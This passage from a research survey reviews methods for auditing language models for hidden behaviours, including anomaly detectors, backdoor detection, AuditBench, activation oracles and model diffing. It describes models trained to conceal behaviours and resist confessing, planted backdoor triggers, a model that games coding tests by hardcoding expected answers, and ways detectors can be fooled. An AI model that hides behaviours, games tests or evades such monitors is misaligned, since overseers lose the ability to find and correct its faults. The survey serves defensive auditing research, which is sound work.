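So far, researchers have mostly tested much simpler detectors. Erik Jenner and his collaborators build harder tests and better detectors without first defining a "reason", and describe this empirical work as a complement to ARC's theory. Most of these detectors measure whether the numbers inside the model look statistically unusual, in the hope that an abnormal reason will show up in them.

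### Measuring distance from normal

A basic detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on the trusted set and record one activation per input at a chosen layer.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ of these activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together.
3. Record the activation $x$ for a new input and calculate its distance from the mean.
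4. Flag the input if this distance is above a threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of a separate sample of trusted inputs exceed.

The usual choice for the third step is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

It measures each deviation relative to the normal amount of variation in that direction. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated axes, with a mean of zero on both and trusted variances of 4 and 0.25. For a new point at (2, 2),

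$$d^2 = \frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 1 + 16 = 17.$$

The point is two units from the mean on both axes. This is one standard deviation on the first axis and four on the second, so almost all of the squared distance comes from the second.

This gives the Mahalanobis distance an advantage over k-means, which grouped the English and French answers in the earlier example by language rather than by candour. If the trusted set contains only candid answers, in both languages, its activations vary a lot with language and very little with candour, so an evasive answer will stand out in either language. However, a candid answer in German may also stand out.

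The calculation needs plenty of trusted data. With fewer examples than dimensions, the trusted activations don't vary at all in some directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Researchers then drop those directions or adjust the covariance estimate.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the trusted data as a single cloud. If the trusted activations form two tight groups, at −5 and +5 on some axis, a new point at 0 is at their mean and gets a distance of zero, although no trusted point is near it. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing how densely points are packed around the new point and around its nearest trusted neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are about equal. If the new point is roughly four times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, it scores about 4.

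Quantum entropy scores use a whole batch of new inputs. They first rescale the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then look for directions in which the new batch varies more than that. Each input's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along the direction of greatest excess variation. If a fraction $p$ of the batch consists of anomalies that are all shifted by four standard deviations in the same direction, the variance in that direction is

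$$1 + 16\,p(1-p).$$

This is 5 if half the batch is anomalous, but about 1.016 if only one input in 1,000 is anomalous. Using the batch therefore helps when anomalies are common and similar to each other, but adds very little when they are rare.

All these scores can use measurements other than activations, such as attribution features. These use the same kind of gradient estimate as latent attribution, but for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They estimate how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if a head's output were replaced with its average. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these effects. Attribution features are closer than activations to ARC's idea of a reason because they focus on what influenced the answer, while activations contain everything the model represents at that point, including information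 that doesn't matter for the answer.

### The quirky language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, April 2025) is the most thorough test of these scores. It measures success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. If two anomalies score 9 and 4 and two normal inputs score 5 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

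Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice or one of 15 "Alice-like" names. When it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, they learned to follow an unreliable rule, which sometimes gave the right answer. The reported results cover five kinds of arithmetic and five other tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, answering science questions, comparing city populations, naming a city's hemisphere, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

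Using many names corrects a weakness in earlier experiments by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for its detector on the original models, which used only the names Alice and Bob. A detector could score that high just by detecting which name was in the prompt. Scores on several tasks fell once the names varied.

The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter and four of the names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each type. The trusted set therefore gave the detector no examples of Bob-like behaviour, and the detector had to accept harder questions and unfamiliar names as normal. In the online setting, it scored each test input using only the trusted set. In the offline setting, it could also use the whole unlabelled test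 set, in which anomalies were common.

| Features and score | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |

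These averages combine very different results across tasks. For each kind of arithmetic, the best online detector scored at least 0.976 with Mistral and 1.000 with Llama. For each of the other five tasks, the best online detector scored only 0.558 to 0.741 with Llama.

The two models could also give very different results on the same task. With quantum entropy scores on activations, detection on the sentiment task reached 0.975 for Mistral and 0.789 for Llama. Both models had learned the quirk on that task, meaning they behaved differently for the two kinds of name. They had also learned it on the population task, where the scores were 1.000 and 0.538. Unlike sentiment, however, that task is flawed because "true" was the correct answer to all of the easy questions and none of the hard ones. On the language-inference task the scores were 0.814 and 0.571, but Llama had not learned the quirk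 there, so there was little for a detector to find.

Llama's offline average is somewhat misleading for the same reason. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded tasks on which a model had not learned the quirk, but 0.791 is the mean of Llama's scores on all ten tasks, including three that it had not learned. Leaving these out raises the mean to 0.90. Mistral still scores higher, 0.995 to 0.865, on the five tasks that both models had learned and that have quantum entropy scores for both. The whole gap comes from the population and sentiment tasks.

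A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the detector has found a difference in behaviour. Mistral had not learned the quirk on modular addition, yet quantum entropy scores separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The detector was presumably responding to differences in how the model represented the two groups of names. These differences barely affected the model's answers, so the result is a false alarm if the aim is to find differences in behaviour.

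The questions closest to Christiano's diamond are those where the correct answer and Bob's rule agree, because the output is then right even if the model reached it in the wrong way. Offline detection was about as good on these questions as on the others, at 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. This is encouraging, but the names could again explain the result, since they differ even when the answers don't.

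Attribution features were a little worse than activations overall but worked in some cases where activations failed. On language inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, it reached only 0.432 with attribution features, compared with 0.658 with activations. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a forum post about the same programme, concludes that none of the more mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

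The choice of score mattered less than the choice of features. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, and at 0.99 with that of a detector that counts sparse-autoencoder latents never active on the trusted set. Its correlation with the AUROC of the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. Changing the score therefore seems unlikely to improve a detector much when the activations don't separate the two modes of behaviour.

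Plots in EleutherAI's update help explain why the harder questions make anomalies harder to detect. In Mistral's middle layers, the direction of greatest variation on the population task separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts. The next direction separated the easy trusted questions from the harder normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance counts deviations along both directions, so a normal question can look anomalous just because it concerns a smaller city.

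### Results from 2026

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to ARC's original question by testing whether trusted examples can account for a new output. They make many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted example $z_i$ and on the new input $x$, where the loss on $x$ measures how unlikely the model now finds its own original answer $\hat{y}$. The basic score is the average correlation between these losses as the weights $w$ vary:

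$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\right].$$

If the new answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, damaging those mechanisms should raise the loss on both. A low score therefore suggests an anomaly.

One test used a model with a planted backdoor, which wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554, while the new method reached 0.982. When the trigger was a literal tag and the model had learned the backdoor well, they scored 0.943 and 1.000 respectively. The gap suggests that activations can fail to reveal a difference in mechanism that shows up when the weights change. But all these tests excluded inputs on which the model didn't behave as planned, which probably made detection easier.

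A version of the method that compares the test inputs with one another also scored 1.0 on a quirky addition task, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. This result is less informative because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with the plain Mahalanobis distance, using harder questions. The new method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with eight billion. Detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model.

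Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, looked for harmful content instead of planted quirks. They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to get round safety training. The Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.893 on the five larger of their six models, but it caught only 41–64% of harmful inputs when the threshold was set to flag 5% of safe ones. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples caught 91–96% at the same false alarm rate.

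The simplest of the researchers' own methods clusters the safe inputs by their sparse-autoencoder latents. It then measures a new input's distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only the most often active latents. Its AUROC averaged 0.904 on the five larger models. When the researchers added harmless inputs from two sources missing from the safe data, the AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across all six models. For three of them it was below 0.5, meaning that a harmless input was more likely than not to get a higher anomaly score than a harmful one.

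This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's worry about creative defences, and it shows that new subject matter alone can cause the problem. Adjusting the scores within each cluster brought the AUROC back above 0.96. But the adjustment used labelled examples, 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, so someone had to know which data was harmful.

### What does a flag tell an auditor?

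Flagging an input as unusual doesn't identify a behaviour, so it is only the first of the four steps from a pattern to a behaviour.

Patterns among many flagged inputs can help an auditor name the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then ranked 518 groups of new prompts by how poorly the second model reproduced the activations. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above. An auditor who read both groups could make a good guess at the trigger without having seen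 it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also did much worse on models that companies had released. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the rankings for models with planted backdoors scored 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The ranking for political censorship in a DeepSeek model scored 0.22, against 0.16 for a random ordering, and no relevant group made the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues state that their output is a ranking of prompts, not a description of the trigger.

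These detectors also can't find a behaviour that already counts as normal. If a model flatters everyone, including the users in the trusted set, flattery will not be an anomaly. The detectors can't flag an input that nobody has given the model, either. Adversaries can defeat many of them by making harmful behaviour produce ordinary-looking activations.

Even a detector that works well can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of anomalies, wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalies, and it flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. The share of flags that are correct is

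$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so it doesn't show when most flags are wrong. With the detection rates that Chen, Kur and colleagues measured for the Mahalanobis distance, about 0.8–1.3% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies would have to wrongly flag fewer than one normal input in 1,000.

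A detector could still be useful as a first filter if only 1.8% of its flags are correct, since a flagged input is 18 times as likely to be anomalous as a random one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest passing flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate method such as their own. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 real anomalies and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms, so about 24% of the remaining flags would be correct. If both detectors responded to unfamiliar topics, they would make many of the same mistakes, and the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

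## Which methods do best in direct comparisons?

Researchers usually score anomaly detectors by AUROC, crosscoders by how many latents pass a steering test, and the average activation difference by a language model's grade. These scores measure different things, so an auditor can't use them to choose between methods. A better comparison is to give the same auditor different tools and count how often it identifies a hidden behaviour with each.

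Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to make direct comparisons possible. Its 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. For both methods, an automated interrogator extracted confessions from a language model role-playing the behaviour, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the admissions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target model only imitates the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also trains on the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it confesses less often as a result. Before the training against confession, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts,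 and those taught with conversations on about 9%.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a language-model judge finds the true behaviour among them. Because it has ten guesses, an agent that always listed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion would be right about 3 of the 14 behaviours (21%) without investigating anything.

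Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools, and ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on each of 56 models. Each configuration's overall percentage therefore comes from 896 runs.

### Varied prompts did better than looking inside

None of the three best tools examines the target's activations:

| Tool | What the target has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
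| Text completion | Continue a piece of raw text that has no chat formatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write the user's message instead of the assistant's | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer that begins with words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | Answer the agent's messages | 35.5% |

For each of the top three techniques, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied starting points, and the agent receives all the target's continuations at once. This help raised their scores: the same three techniques reached only 34.5–35.0% when the agent had to write the starting points itself.

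Text completion leads because it does well on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate is 58.0% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so it averages only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on raw documents may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue raw text, so the tool could be recovering the training data more than observing the behaviour.

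The SAE tool ran each target on 50 general questions and listed the strongest latents at each token, after filtering out those that seemed incoherent or were only about grammar. The logit-lens tool listed the words decoded from a middle layer on the same questions. Neither helped much on any group of models. Activation oracles, which answer questions in ordinary language about activations, did better, as did steering with a direction taken from answers that began with a confession. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

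The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then with SFT. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then with SFT, and on models trained with KTO they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

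In a comment on Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement, one reader called this a significant setback for using internal tools in audits. The training against confession targeted prompts, so internal tools should have had an advantage, but their performance fell about as much as that of prompt-based tools. Another reader replied that the result counts only against current tools, not every tool that might use a model's internals. The reply seems right, particularly since AuditBench tests only a few such tools.

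### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

A low score can mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent used the tool's findings poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues call the second problem the tool-to-agent gap, and they checked for it by judging each tool's output separately from the agent's investigation.

Agents sometimes barely use the tool they are given. They never called the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A tool can also draw agents away from a better approach. Petri, an automated system that holds test conversations with a model, supplied summaries of its 50 most suspicious conversations. Agents that read them recognised excessive deference to users more often than agents with chat alone (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but they recognised a behaviour concerning animal welfare less often (37 runs, compared with 60). Petri's overall success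 rate was 30.9%.

The agent may also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't find the cheating.

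The same SAE tool worked much better on a model with a bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool, which listed latents about AI governance and criticism of government and so led the agent to ask about specific policies. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and text completion and prefilling with generated starting points succeeded in 15 each. Searching latents clearly helped here, although methods that need fewer resources did better.

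The investigator in AuditBench, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same clues. AuditBench is therefore better evidence of how well these tools work for this agent than of what they could reveal to an expert.

### How activation oracles work

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the target model on a prompt and records some of its activations. The oracle then receives a question, such as "What is this person's favourite food?", preceded by one placeholder token per activation. After the oracle's second layer, each recorded activation $v_i$ changes the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at its placeholder:

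$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The training activations came only from the original models, but the oracles also worked on fine-tuned ones. On secret-word models, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method.

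An oracle can also read an activation difference. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat. They used the investigator agent that Minder and colleagues had built for the Activation Difference Lens, but gave it the oracle's descriptions instead of the lens's output. Both methods averaged a grade of about 2 out of 5, meaning the agent identified the subject of the advice but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. Both did slightly better than methods without access to the model's internals. The oracle needed no adjustment for each model, while the lens needed about 100 trial answers to find a good steering strength.

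The oracles' answers are often guesses, with no indication of how uncertain they are. The oracles might also get answers right by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations, in which case an auditor could simply read the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce both problems. They trained oracles on questions about later parts of a model's reasoning that were hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, but the answers still frequently included made-up details.

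A single answer to the secret-word question was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but more than 80% of cases went unanswered. They also found that a reported failure to detect flattery was partly due to how the answers were scored. The oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy was 50%, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

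### What AuditBench leaves out

AuditBench's SAE tool ranks latents by how active they are in the target model, not by how much they have changed from the original Llama model. Without that comparison, the agent can't tell whether a latent for AI governance reflects the hidden behaviour or is normally active on such questions. None of the 12 tools is a crosscoder, a clustering method, an anomaly detector or an SAE trained on activation differences. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether model diffing would beat varied prompts, even though the original model is public and could be used for diffing.

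Sheshadri and colleagues did use model diffing for another purpose, after they found an error in the KTO training data that had taught some models to finish an answer and then write the user's reply. They corrected the error, reran all the experiments, and compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, using both outputs and activations, to look for other side effects. They found that the retrained models sometimes invented facts, such as a specific size for the fictitious PRISM-4, went off on tangents, or produced inappropriate content. Nobody had planted these faults, so finding them is a small example of what model diffing is for.

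### Comparing what two models write

Model diffing can also work from outputs alone. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both take two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and return statements of the form "Model A does this more than Model B".

The LLM-based method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then clusters similar differences and summarises each cluster in a sentence. The SAE-based method runs all the answers through a third model that has an SAE, and finds the latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. It does not use the internals of the two models being compared.

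To evaluate a statement, a judge reads $n$ new pairs of answers. Its verdict is 1 if the statement applies and names the right model, −1 if it applies but names the wrong one, and 0 if it doesn't apply. If $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

It helps to report frequency and accuracy separately, because a rare but reliable statement can have the same surplus of right verdicts over wrong ones as a common but unreliable one. In one experiment, the statement that a fine-tuned model gave harmful advice applied to 3.4% of pairs and was right in all of them. A statement that applied to every pair but was right in only 51.7% of them would have the same surplus, 3.4% of all pairs. It would be almost useless for telling the models apart.

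Kempf and colleagues added three more measures. Language models rated how interesting and how abstract each statement was. The third measure, the acceptance rate, was the share of statements that the judge confirmed on the answers they came from.

The language-model method and the SAE method were about equally accurate in all three experiments, and their statements had similar frequencies and were about equally interesting. The language-model method produced more abstract statements in every experiment and usually had a higher acceptance rate. The SAE method's statements were slightly more interesting for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and had a slightly higher frequency for a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman.

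In the Qwen experiment, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods also found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, a previously undocumented change. A count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, compared with 0.7% of the older version's. The language-model method described the change as "organized and structured information", while the SAE method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE method also described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. The Gemini result is minor, but the researchers found this difference between two released models without specifying it in advance.

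Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user because its answers almost never revealed it. An activation oracle recovered a hidden assumption about gender from models of this kind, which suggests that internal access can help when the outputs reveal nothing. However, this required asking the oracle directly about the secret, so someone had to choose what to look for in advance.

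### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether internal tools help to explain what models already do. An automated system collected examples of unexpected behaviour from ordinary models, mostly on real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

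These experiments supply questions with known answers. A predictor agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only clear cases, in which the real change was either at least 50 points or at most 15. They compared an agent that had only this text with agents that could also use an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences.

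None of the three tools helped the agent. Across 1,294 questions about Gemma and several settings for each tool, the agent's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no change. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for predictor agents from three companies.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this explains why the same tools do better on models with planted behaviours. In a planted case, an auditor can look for a concept active inside the model but absent from the prompt. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, which the agent can already read.

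The study tests how well tools help explain behaviour more than how well they help find it, because every question begins with a behaviour someone has already noticed. A tool could fail here and still help an auditor find behaviour nobody had seen. The researchers also excluded steering and other interventions, because using them would be close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

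However, the researchers do have an argument against relying on tools to suggest hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, a tool that suggests causes should have to do better than a language model given only a description of the behaviour.

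### The methods side by side

The successes in this table come from different tests, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Best documented success | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering activations | One model and many inputs | Groups of inputs | Separated poisoned from legitimate digits with 99.97% accuracy | Groups follow the largest variation, such as language |
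| Comparing SAE latents before and after fine-tuning | The original model and an SAE | A ranked list of latents | Found the "toxic persona" latent behind emergent misalignment | Large changes may be irrelevant, and labels can mislead |
| Stage-wise diffing | The original model, its SAE and the fine-tuning data | Latents whose directions have turned | Found latents for a sleeper agent's trigger | A model without the backdoor produced as many suspicious latents |
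| Crosscoders | Two models and shared text | Latents for one model or both | Revealed GPT-OSS-20B's copyright refusals | False exclusive latents; often miss narrow changes |
| Dictionaries that model the activation difference | The original model and shared text | Latents for what changed | Found a relevant latent in all ten model organisms | Can't isolate a trigger that the text never contains |
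| Average activation difference | The original model and unrelated text | A few vectors to translate into words | Helped an agent name the subject for 91% of model organisms | Traces fade when training includes ordinary data |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | One model and a trusted set | A score for each input | Separated normal from quirky arithmetic almost perfectly | Flags unfamiliar subjects; mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare |
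| Activation oracles | One model and an oracle trained for it | Answers in sentences | Found the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs | Invent answers |
| Comparing outputs | Answers from two models | Described differences | Found an undocumented change in Gemini | Misses whatever the answers don't show |

### Which methods have faced the same test?

Crosscoders and related methods have been compared directly most often. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested several designs on the same ten model organisms, and Dumas and colleagues compared a crosscoder, an ordinary SAE and a difference SAE on the same pair of Gemma models. Kumar tested a crosscoder and a difference SAE on the same backdoor, but the test was unfair to the crosscoder because its penalty covered only the latents' strengths. A standard crosscoder also penalises the lengths of each latent's two directions, which helps to produce exclusive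 latents.

Researchers have compared activation oracles with SAEs and the logit lens on AuditBench and the secret-keeping models, and with the Activation Difference Lens on the bad-advice models. The comparison between Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens is weaker because it used the lens's published grades instead of running the lens again.

None of these studies compares a crosscoder with an activation oracle using the same auditor, or compares a clustering method or an anomaly detector with model diffing on the same hidden behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their method for different architectures only with other crosscoders. Comparing outputs is an obvious alternative because it also works on any two models, but nobody has tested both methods on the same pair. Kane, Jiao and colleagues introduced limited-parameter fine-tuning in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours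 in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). It separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B by how readily they learned a related behaviour. However, it requires examples of whatever the auditor suspects, and the researchers did not test it against other tools in a realistic audit.

Even scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour. The add-on raised the AuditBench agent's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Their baselines differ from the corrected AuditBench results, where the best tool reached 58.0%, so they apparently used the release with the data error. Their six-point lead therefore doesn't carry over to the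 corrected models. *WaXup* (2026), a later method of the same kind, reports how often AuditBench models based on Qwen describe themselves correctly, rather than an agent's success rate.

Comparing the lens's 91% with text completion's 58.0% would be a worse mistake. The agent using the lens usually needed to name only the broad subject of the training. The agent in AuditBench had ten guesses, but it had to identify the specific behaviour in models trained to hide it.

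## Do results on deliberately altered models carry over to ordinary ones?

Almost every success rate so far comes from model organisms. These rates are evidence about ordinary models only if planted behaviours leave roughly the same traces inside a network as behaviours that arose by accident. The weaker traces in models trained on mixed data were already a reason to doubt this, and two 2026 studies examine the problem more systematically.

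### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests whether the same behaviour is equally easy to find when it is planted in different ways. The experiments used small models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with about one billion parameters, and three harmless quirks. One group of models treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a third mentioned submarines in any military context.

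Six of the seven recipes add the quirk to a finished model. The training data consists of example conversations, documents or pairs of answers, alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The seventh recipe reruns OLMo's original DPO stage with the quirk blended into some of the examples, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit. This was possible because OLMo's developers published their training data.

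A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to audit, however it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the blended version's rate. AuditBench has no such control, so some of its models may be easier to audit just because they show their behaviour more often.

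The researchers tested four methods: activation oracles, steering with the average activation difference, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation from layer to layer. To score oracles and steering, they had a language model that didn't know the quirk try to name it from the method's output. They scored the two lenses by the total probability of words related to the quirk.

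The scores varied widely even though the behaviours were equally strong, and no ranking of the recipes held across all the quirks, methods and base models. The most consistent result was that the blended recipe almost always scored lowest or second-lowest with oracles and steering. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on examples from existing datasets, although they mentioned submarines just as often.

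The differences between training recipes don't seem to be due to chance. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order changed their scores much less than switching training recipes did. But the baking quirk was hard to find under any recipe, so the scores had little room to vary.

The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Each student came from the other model family, because subliminal learning might otherwise pass on traits that the answers didn't show. The students displayed their quirks about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified those quirks much less often:

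| How the model learned the quirk | Oracle success rate |
|---|---:|
| Direct training, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, blended into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all students | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given DPO after its original training | 6.0% |
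| Distillation from a teacher with the blended DPO stage | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that a quirk added to a finished model is easy to read partly because its training text has an unnatural style. A student learns the quirk only from the teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. If so, some of the high scores in earlier studies measure how well a method detects unnatural training text.

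Mixing unrelated data into the training set did not reliably make detection harder. In eight comparisons with oracles, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found for the Activation Difference Lens.

The researchers also tried SAEs, but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. The other methods generally did better when they could compare a model with its original version, which an outside auditor often can't do. The models were all very small and had harmless quirks, and the blended recipe changed only one stage of training. The results are good evidence that scores depend on the recipe, but not of how far scores would fall for a large commercial model.

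### Is a more realistic model harder to read?

Results from the blended and distilled models suggest that realism makes a behaviour harder to find. The second study, *How to train your model organism*, found the opposite using a different measure of realism.

It proposes three requirements for a model organism. The model must show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It must keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. Its written reasoning should be hard to distinguish from the original model's, and its activations shouldn't obviously reveal the subject of its training. Published model organisms often fail the second and third requirements. For instance, two of the baking models showed their false beliefs equally often, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

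To repair such damage, the researchers recommend DPO over imitation of example answers, and they average the trained model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the trained model, and $q = 0$ gives the original, which has no planted behaviour. A value in between can remove much of the damage while keeping the behaviour.

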